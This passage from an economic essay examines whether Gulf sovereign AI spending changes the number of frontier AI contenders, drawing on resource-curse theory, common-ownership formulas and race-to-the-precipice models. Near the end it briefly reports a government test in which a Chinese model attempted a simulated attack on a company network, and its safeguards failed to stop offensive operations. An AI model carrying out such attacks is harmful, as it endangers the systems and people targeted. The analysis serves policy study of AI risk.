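The UAE has a minister for AI who can issue binding orders, and agencies that connect their systems late face fines. An Emirati adviser said that ministries told to connect ask "by when", not "why". In Kuwait, a senior official described needing "three signatures, three calendars" to release a dataset. Kuwaiti accounting rules treat rented AI chips as long-term assets, and departments lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year. Dubai lets departments reuse their savings, and its digital programme has, by its own account, avoided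 about $196 million in staff costs.

Google's experience in Kuwait shows the effect. The company signed a framework agreement with the government in January 2023, but more than two years later it had still not received a data-centre licence.

The study is good evidence that money alone does not get AI into use, but it has weaknesses as a test of the curse. Albous and colleagues treat Kuwait and the UAE as similar in population, although the UAE has more than twice as many people. They looked at chatbots and government apps, not frontier models, and took some of the figures on Dubai's success from its own agencies. Their interviewees also blamed Kuwait's parliament for delays, but the emir had dissolved it three months before the interviews began. If parliament had been the main obstacle, Kuwait should have sped up noticeably afterwards. It still has no national AI champion, so the ministries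 and the budget rules are more likely causes.

Albous and colleagues praise the UAE for its concentrated authority, which is also different from what Mehlum and colleagues mean by good institutions. Concentrated authority speeds up decisions, but it doesn't stop officials from making them to benefit their friends, as the rule of law does. A government with concentrated authority and weak rule of law will approve a foolish project as fast as a wise one. Albous and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend an independent audit office and a legal right to challenge automated decisions. Kuwait's slowness has presumably deprived it of some useful services, but it may also have prevented some expensive mistakes.

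### Norway, Russia and Kazakhstan

Norway follows Hartwick's rule more openly than any Gulf state. The government puts its net oil and gas income into a fund that invests only abroad, and aims to withdraw no more than about 3% of the fund's value a year. The fund was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025. Keeping the money abroad limits Dutch disease, and the withdrawal rule protects the budget from price swings.

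The fund has made a lot of money from AI without setting out to invest in it. It buys small stakes in thousands of listed companies, and in 2025 it owned more than 1% of Nvidia, a holding worth tens of billions of dollars. It cannot buy shares in unlisted companies such as OpenAI, so it missed the private funding rounds that MGX joined. But it made its gains without holding summit meetings, co-leading funding rounds or predicting which start-ups would succeed.

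Norway has no frontier AI developer either, so its fund supports the point that foreign shares preserve wealth without creating skill. Norwegians learned the oil business through government policy instead. From the late 1970s, when awarding drilling licences, the government favoured foreign oil companies that did research in Norway, and it built up a state company, Statoil, alongside them. It could make those demands because the companies wanted licences that only it could grant. Norway also had a working democracy and honest officials before it found oil, which makes its success hard to copy.

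Russia has the opposite problem from the UAE. It trains many excellent mathematicians and programmers at home, and its companies Yandex and Sber have built their own language models. But the United States and its allies cut off its supply of advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yandex's largest supercomputer in 2021 had about 1,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The 35,000 processors that the UAE's G42 was allowed to buy in November 2025 have over 250 times as much computing power, by the American measure of chip performance.

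Some of Russia's skilled engineers left as well. When Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024, it kept a group of engineers outside the country and became Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam. Within about a year, Nebius had a contract with Microsoft worth over $17 billion. Hartwick's rule works least well for investment in skills, because trained people can leave the country. However, Russia is weak evidence about the effects of oil in particular, because war and sanctions would have hurt its AI industry even if it had never exported any.

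Kazakhstan is closer to the Gulf model but has a much smaller budget, with roughly $60 billion in its national oil fund. In December 2024, researchers at Nazarbayev University released a Kazakh language model built on Meta's Llama. In July 2025, the government opened a supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips, with help from Presight, a G42 company. It is too early to tell whether local skill will follow, but Kazakhstan's example shows that a country can buy a respectable start in AI for far less than a gigawatt campus costs, and that G42 has become a supplier to other oil states.

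### Is AI income a rent?

A Gulf state could diversify its economy on paper and remain a rentier state if data centres replaced oil as a source of foreign income that requires little local work. Beblawi's four features of a rentier state can help check whether this has happened.

Data centres need even fewer workers than oil. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and that about 100 would work there once it was finished. Even if those 100 jobs covered only the first 200 megawatts, there would be one job for every two megawatts. At that rate, Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus would employ about 2,500 people, or less than 0.1% of the UAE's workforce, compared with Beblawi's figure of 2% to 3% for oil.

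This matters more in Saudi Arabia than in Abu Dhabi. Phenomenal World reports that Saudi youth unemployment is around 15% and that graduates and school leavers take an average of 40 weeks to find work. It also cites Saudi research identifying women and young people as the groups most at risk of losing jobs to AI. A data centre might therefore bring in foreign revenue while the software it runs eliminates some of the office jobs young Saudis would otherwise get.

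The money would also come largely from abroad and go mostly to the state, through companies such as G42 and Humain. It would take a long time to dominate the economy, if it ever did, so the comparison fails on one of the four features.

Most of this income is not rent in the economist's sense, though. When oil costs $10 a barrel to produce and sells for $70, rent is 86% of the price. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion and earns $12 billion a year. About $7.1 billion of that covers wear, $2.4 billion provides a 6% return on the capital, and $0.5 billion pays for electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rent is the remaining $2 billion or so, or 16% of revenue. If competitors cut the price of computing by a fifth, this rent would disappear, and the owner would earn about 5% on the capital instead of 6%.

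Any rent that remains may come more from permission than from efficiency. Beblawi describes the *kafil*, a Gulf citizen who lends his name to a foreign business in return for a share of its income. His signature is valuable because the law requires it. G42 can import advanced chips without a licence until April 2027, while most other Emirati companies need one, so part of its profit may likewise come from this permission rather than from how well it operates. Unlike Saudi Arabia's oil deposits, this advantage depends on Washington, which can withdraw the permission.

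Shares in AI companies are harder to classify. If OpenAI and Anthropic face strong competition, their owners will earn an ordinary return on risky capital. But if two or three companies control the market, part of their profit will be a monopoly rent, and a Gulf fund that owns shares will collect some of it from customers worldwide. Abu Dhabi would benefit from that as a shareholder, but as a customer it would be better off with strong competition.

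### The comparison with oil concessions

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares "sovereign AI" with the oil concessions of the early twentieth century. Those contracts gave foreign companies exclusive rights to oil over large territories. Nvidia and others use the phrase "sovereign AI" to sell governments the means of producing AI at home.

They first compare Nvidia's sales talk with Aramco's. When American companies owned Aramco, before the Saudi state bought it, the company called its work an "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to present it as a builder of the Saudi nation. Nvidia now speaks similarly of partnership and national leadership. The message suits both sides, because the company gets land and energy while the government gets to look modern.

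Technical terms can also hide a political choice. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, settled disputes with Iran through complicated royalty formulas. Arguing about the numbers kept both sides from discussing who should control the oil. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in cloud companies that offer encryption as a "sovereignty control" while keeping the power to shut off the service.

Yew and colleagues' most useful point is about training. Oil companies mostly trained local workers to operate the companies' own equipment, so many producing countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised their oil. Nvidia is training Saudi scientists and engineers too, which raises the question of whether those people could work with another supplier's tools. Yew and colleagues note that the commercial licence for Nvidia's model-building software starts at $4,500 per chip a year. That is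 about $158 million a year for 35,000 chips, a small sum next to the price of the hardware. The stronger tie is probably engineers' reluctance to start again after five years with one company's tools.

Yew and colleagues admit the comparison is imperfect. AI companies come to the Gulf to sell, rather than to buy something that was already there, as oil companies did. The Gulf states are also rich customers now and own shares in several of the sellers, and nobody forces them to sign deals.

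The history is also less gloomy than the argument suggests, because Saudi Arabia learned the oil business even though it began with a foreign-owned concession. It bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, kept many of its managers and methods, and ended up with one of the most capable oil companies in the world. Aramco now owns 49% of Humain.

But a Gulf government would find it much harder to repeat that success with AI. The American economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a host country's bargaining power grows once a foreign company has invested in a mine or an oil field, because the company can't take the investment away. Saudi Arabia could nationalise Aramco profitably because the oil stayed in the ground. In many AI deals, however, the host pays for the buildings and the foreign tenant keeps the model. If Abu Dhabi fell out with OpenAI, it would be left with the halls, the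 cooling pipes and some ageing chips, while OpenAI could move its work to Texas.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the resource curse from oil states to the whole world in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies now have a selfish reason to invest in people, because people's work produces their taxes and profits. If AI could do nearly all of that work more cheaply, this reason would disappear. Governments would draw their income from AI, much as rentier states do from oil, and ordinary people would lose the bargaining power their labour gives them. Drago and Laine want to prevent this by spreading AI's abilities widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

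The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour and on the profits going to a few owners. If many companies offered equally good AI, competition would pass much of the benefit to customers through lower prices, leaving less rent for anyone to live on.

The Gulf's record complicates the comparison with rentier states. Beblawi, who did not admire the system, wrote that Gulf governments provided health care, education and other services free or very cheaply, and that these were usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Rulers who had little need to tax their citizens still spent heavily on them, whether from duty or to buy loyalty.

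Drago and Laine could answer that a gift is less secure than a right, and Beblawi would agree, since he describes these benefits as favours from the ruler. But his account of foreign workers is harder to fit into their argument. Foreigners do much of the productive work in the Gulf but have no political rights there, while citizens receive the benefits even though the economy needs their labour less. Foreigners have not gained power by being economically useful, and citizens have been protected by their nationality, at least while the oil money lasts.

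The main disagreement is therefore about institutions, as it was for Mehlum and colleagues. Norwegians kept control of their oil wealth because they already had elections, courts and a free press when it arrived. An optimist can expect voters in other democracies to keep control of AI income in the same way. A pessimist can reply that voters won many of their rights when governments needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and may find those rights harder to defend once governments no longer need them in those roles.

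The Gulf governments would probably feel the change less than most. They already rely largely on income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work, whereas a country such as Germany pays for its hospitals and pensions mainly by taxing wages and spending. Foreign clerks, accountants and programmers have the most to lose in the Gulf, because their right to stay usually depends on having a job.

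## Does this money change the number of serious AI contenders?

The income and power AI brings its owners depend partly on how many developers can build the best models. A serious contender is a developer or state that can train models at or near the frontier and keep doing so. It must own or rent enough advanced chips for a frontier training run and related experiments. It also needs a team that has trained a large model from scratch and could train the next one. Its models have to come close to the best on a wide range of hard tests, and it needs funding that will last.

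Frontier AI gets harder to keep funding every year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A developer that started with a $280 million training run of 10²⁶ operations and kept up with that growth for three years would then pay between $2.2 billion and $12 billion for a single run.

A developer has to meet all four conditions, since money cannot replace a missing team and a good team can do little without chips. The verdicts below, for the end of 2026, are rough because no developer publishes all the information needed to settle them.

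| Developer or state | Compute | Talent | Models near the frontier | Lasting finance | Serious contender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | yes | yes | yes | yes, though OpenAI needs new investors | yes |
| Meta, SpaceX (xAI) | yes | yes | close | yes | probably |
| Leading Chinese developers | limited by US chip controls | yes | close behind | probably | yes, several |
| Mistral | small, with large plans | yes | behind | improving | not yet |
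| Cohere | small | yes | behind | partly from government | no |
| UAE | growing | a capable team, mostly hired from abroad | behind | yes | not yet |
| Saudi Arabia | small | thin | no | strained | no |

The Chinese row is based partly on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

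The UAE comes closer than Saudi Arabia to being a serious contender, because a team in Abu Dhabi trained the K2-Horizon models from scratch, but those models remain well behind the leaders.

### The claim to be a third centre

In 2025 Gulf states hoped to become what a Saudi-based executive, quoted in Just Security, called the "third epicenter" of AI, after the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. All other countries share the remaining 10%, so one of them could rank third with a few per cent.

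Even the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would leave the Gulf far behind the United States. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the campus would cost $200 billion. Four American technology companies were on course to spend $650 billion in 2026, enough to cover that cost in less than four months.

The claim is more convincing for capital, since few other places have state funds that can invest several billion dollars at a time in AI companies. But when Abu Dhabi's money pays for chips in Texas, it enlarges the American centre. Just Security expects the UAE to keep finding foreign AI investments more attractive than building at home, partly because G42 has less talent and capacity than the American hyperscalers. Emirati officials have also sounded more modest than the slogan. The UAE's minister of state for AI has presented the programme as a measured expansion rather than building "blindly" ahead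 of demand.

The Gulf is better described as a regional hub. It may well become the main place from which American companies serve users in the Middle East and parts of South Asia and Africa. That would be a good business, but it would not make the Gulf a third source of frontier models.

### A new contender

Gulf money has had its clearest effect on the Gulf's own developers. The university institute training K2-Horizon would not exist without Abu Dhabi's government, and no outside investor was waiting to fund one. Almost all of that capability therefore exists because of Gulf money, but it isn't yet enough to make the UAE a serious contender.

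Abu Dhabi could still become a serious contender. It has the money and, at least until April 2027, easy access to chips. But it would have to reserve a large share of those chips for its own researchers, even though American tenants would pay well to use them, and do so again for each new generation of models.

Saudi Arabia has turned to foreign developers. In August 2026, Mistral announced a collaboration with Humain worth "hundreds of millions of Euros" (Mistral, 2026). The two companies plan to build frontier models that work well in Arabic. If they succeed, Humain will have a better product to sell. Whether Saudi Arabia also gains a team that could train the next model alone depends on how much of the work Saudis do. The announcement includes no detail on their share.

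### Mistral, Cohere and xAI

Money that keeps a weaker developer in business can change the number of future contenders, even if it doesn't change the number today. The French company Mistral is the most likely example, because a Gulf fund is helping to build the computing capacity it lacks.

In May 2025 MGX, Bpifrance (the French public investment bank), Mistral and Nvidia formed a joint venture to build an AI campus near Paris. *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia Create JV for French AI Campus* (Che, 2025) gives a target of 1.4 gigawatts and a start by 2028. In June 2026 the partners announced that they now aim for as much as 3 gigawatts across France, that they will soon choose a second site, and that Mistral, a shareholder in the venture, will get computing capacity at every site (Gulf Today, 2026).

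The money announced so far would pay for only a small part of the plan. MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Partners with Nvidia and Mistral* puts the initiative at €7.5 billion, or $8.7 billion. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that would buy about 0.2 of the planned 3 gigawatts, which would cost $120 billion in total. Che also notes that the UAE planned to invest up to €50 billion in French data centres. That maximum, if paid, would roughly cover the first site at its full size.

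Mistral would almost certainly survive without Gulf money. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Samsung, the investment firm PSG Equity and an EU-backed fund led the round, and the investor list in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026) includes no Gulf fund. In July, Microsoft agreed to spend billions on Mistral's European computing capacity. In August, five large European companies and institutions, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, bought computing capacity in data centres that Mistral had not built yet (Stanciuc, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, 2026).

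Surviving is easier than becoming a contender, though. In March Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*). At 2 to 3 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 28 to 41 megawatts, or roughly 1% of the capacity the joint venture hopes to build. If the campus reaches even half its planned size and Mistral can afford to use much of it, MGX will have helped give Europe a plausible contender around the end of the decade. Bpifrance and Nvidia might have found another partner, but probably not one so willing to wait for a return.

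Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments, will get computing capacity from Saudi Arabia. Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026) reports that Humain will dedicate at least 50 megawatts to Cohere's new models from late 2027. This would take about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, at least half the number that American officials approved for Humain in 2025. A site of that size would cost around $2 billion.

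Cohere also has support at home, where the Canadian government's Strategic Response Fund is contributing up to 240 million Canadian dollars to a 725-million-dollar computing project that Cohere will use in Ontario. The Saudi capacity could be several times larger, so it may matter more to Cohere's growth than the French campus does to Mistral's survival. But 50 megawatts would not make Cohere a frontier developer, and much of that capacity may go to serving Middle Eastern customers.

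xAI depends less on Gulf money than it once did. Its parent company, SpaceX, has listed its shares since Humain and MGX invested, as Varghese reports, and can now raise money from anyone with a brokerage account. The Gulf funds may have made xAI's expansion faster or cheaper in early 2026, but Elon Musk would probably have kept it going without them.

### Anthropic's $81 billion

Most of the Gulf's investment in frontier AI has gone to companies that were already contenders. Investing in such a company adds only the capital that other investors would not have supplied. If MGX invested $5 billion and others would have supplied 90% of that anyway, the fund added $500 million. Without MGX as a bidder, the company might also have had to sell its shares at a lower price.

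Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 is the best evidence of how replaceable Gulf money was. The company raised about $81 billion, more than one and a half times what MGX had gathered for its entire first fund. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, which implies orders of well over $500 billion. Real demand was surely lower, because investors in a popular offering often order more shares than they want, expecting to receive only some of them. But even if real demand was only a third of the orders, Anthropic could have sold every share without any Gulf buyers.

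The offering is weaker evidence about earlier years, because private rounds had already financed the company's growth before public investors bought in, and Gulf funds took part in several of those rounds. If MGX bought its earlier shares at an average valuation of $380 billion, it paid about $5.5 billion, or roughly 4% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before it filed to list. Losing that money might have delayed some computing capacity, but it's hard to see how it could have removed Anthropic from the race.

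Gulf money was harder to replace at OpenAI. Without the UAE group in its autumn round, the company would probably have had to shrink the round again or accept an even lower price. But it had raised $122 billion in March, so it would still have been a contender, just with somewhat less computing power.

By the end of 2026, Gulf money had probably not changed the number of serious contenders. It had made some existing ones slightly larger and given Abu Dhabi and Mistral a better chance of becoming contenders later.

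### One shareholder in three rivals

MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in competing companies. When Anthropic takes a customer from OpenAI, an investor who owns both gains on one holding and loses on the other. If managers take account of such investors, they may compete less hard.

Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed the usual way to measure this. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, set out the formula. The managers of company A are assumed to maximise

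π_A + κ π_B,

where π_A and π_B are the profits of A and its rival B. The profit weight κ is how much a dollar of B's profit counts for A's managers:

κ = Σ γ_A β_B / Σ γ_A β_A.

Each sum runs over A's shareholders. For each shareholder, β_A and β_B are the fractions of A and B that it owns, and γ_A is how much A's managers care about its interests. Researchers usually assume managers care about shareholders in proportion to their stakes, so γ_A equals β_A.

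Suppose a founder owns 20% of A and none of B, a fund owns the same percentage of both, and A's other owners are tiny. With 1% of each company, the fund produces a weight of

κ = 0.01² / (0.20² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0025.

A's managers would value a dollar of B's profit at a quarter of a cent. Suppose they are considering a price cut that would earn A $100 million and cost B $250 million.

| Fund's stake in each company | κ | What the price cut is worth to A's managers | Do they cut the price? |
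|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0025 | $99 million | yes |
| 5% | 0.06 | $85 million | yes |
| 20% | 0.50 | −$25 million | no |

In this example, a fund with a 20% stake stops the price cut, but a fund with 1% does not. Backus and colleagues also tried giving small investors more influence than their stakes suggest by using the square root of each stake for γ. Here, that raises the weight for a 1% fund only to about 0.01.

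The result depends on the founder. If A's other owners were all tiny and owned nothing in B, the fund's 1% would be the only sizeable stake, and κ would be close to 1. The formula would then imply that a 1% shareholder can make two rivals behave almost like one company, which is hard to believe. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* (Vravosinos, 2023) argues that the standard model has important deficiencies and that a model of bargaining among shareholders leads to opposite policy conclusions.

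The evidence from other industries is also disputed. Backus and colleagues cite a well-known study that found effects in American airlines and another that found no strong direct relationship with prices in retail banking. They also warn that a common statistical test can find an effect where there is none.

MGX has little influence at Anthropic, regardless of what the formula implies, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote. Amazon, which also invested in OpenAI's March 2026 round, is a much bigger common owner, but its Anthropic shares normally carry no votes.

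Close rivals could compete less aggressively if one fund held large voting stakes in several of them and no founder or foundation outweighed it. A 20% stake in OpenAI would cost $250 billion at its November valuation, while the same share of Mistral would have cost about $5 billion in September. A Gulf fund could therefore become a powerful common owner of second-tier developers much more easily than of leading ones.

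### A race with more teams

More competition usually helps customers, but in AI it may also increase the danger if developers gain speed by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

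A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

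s = μ / (en),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| 9 | 78% | 80% | 80% |

A fourth team raises the risk by 8 to 17 percentage points, but a ninth raises it by only 2 or 3. If there are about eight contenders, as the test above suggests, one more from the Gulf would add much less risk than it would in a race of three. More teams can even reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that sees no need for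 shortcuts.

These percentages illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, who alone can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Each team's capability is drawn from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the most capable, which is plainly untrue of Abu Dhabi today.

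The public-information version fits the Gulf's case better. In it, the leading team's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The leader can therefore be more careful if money strengthens it, but becomes less careful if money helps the runner-up catch up. Funding the fifth or eighth team has no effect unless that team reaches the top two. By this reasoning, MGX's investment in whichever of OpenAI and Anthropic is behind could matter more for safety than everything the Gulf spends on Mistral and Cohere.

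Common ownership would have the opposite effect. If the winner takes all the profit and each team gives a rival's profit the weight κ, then enmity, *e*, is 1 − κ. A weight of 0.0025 would leave enmity almost unchanged, but a weight of 0.5 would cut the risk in the first row of the table from 33% to zero when nobody knows any team's capabilities. An owner large enough to worry a competition regulator might therefore make the race safer, if it could influence the developers.

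Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about the number of companies with a more detailed model. In the model, AI companies choose how much computing power to spend on research, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. A rule that bound all three would stretch this to 69 months. Adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

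Gan also shows why a contender outside an agreement matters. When one of the three companies slows to the safest pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow a common rule, it falls to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

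In September 2026 five American AI developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. No Gulf company signed it, and it doesn't limit the speed of AI development. If Abu Dhabi became a contender, a binding limit would have to include it. Washington would have unusually direct leverage to get Abu Dhabi to accept one, since the UAE needs American chips.

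A developer that is behind may also be more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern among human participants, though players in a simplified game have far less to lose than a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If so, a state that keeps a struggling developer in the race could increase the risk even if that developer never takes the lead.

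### The worry about concentrated power

Reducing the number of contenders is also dangerous, because if three companies under one government control the best AI, they can decide who uses it and at what price, and nobody else can easily check them. Woodward and Rogoyski give an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

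Gulf shareholdings do little to change the number of serious AI contenders. MGX's stakes add an owner to the leading companies but give customers no alternative supplier. A contender in Abu Dhabi would give them one, but a small ruling family would control it, so another country would gain power without its citizens gaining any.

Mistral and Cohere could help more, because a hospital or ministry that loses access to an American model can still do a great deal with a slightly weaker one, especially if it can run the model on its own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models and shared regional capacity to smaller countries for this reason. Gulf support for second-tier developers may therefore reduce dependence on the leaders without intensifying competition among them.

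Weaker models can be dangerous too. In the government test, Kimi K3 completed the simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A developer cannot take back such a model's weights after publishing them.

People who fear a race and people who fear concentrated power disagree partly about how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners on safety. If the gain is small, the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model is low even with many teams, and more contenders are mostly welcome. If the gain is large, each new team near the front adds danger. People who fear concentrated power can accept that and still prefer an extra team, if they worry more about leaving power with the few companies and governments now in the lead.
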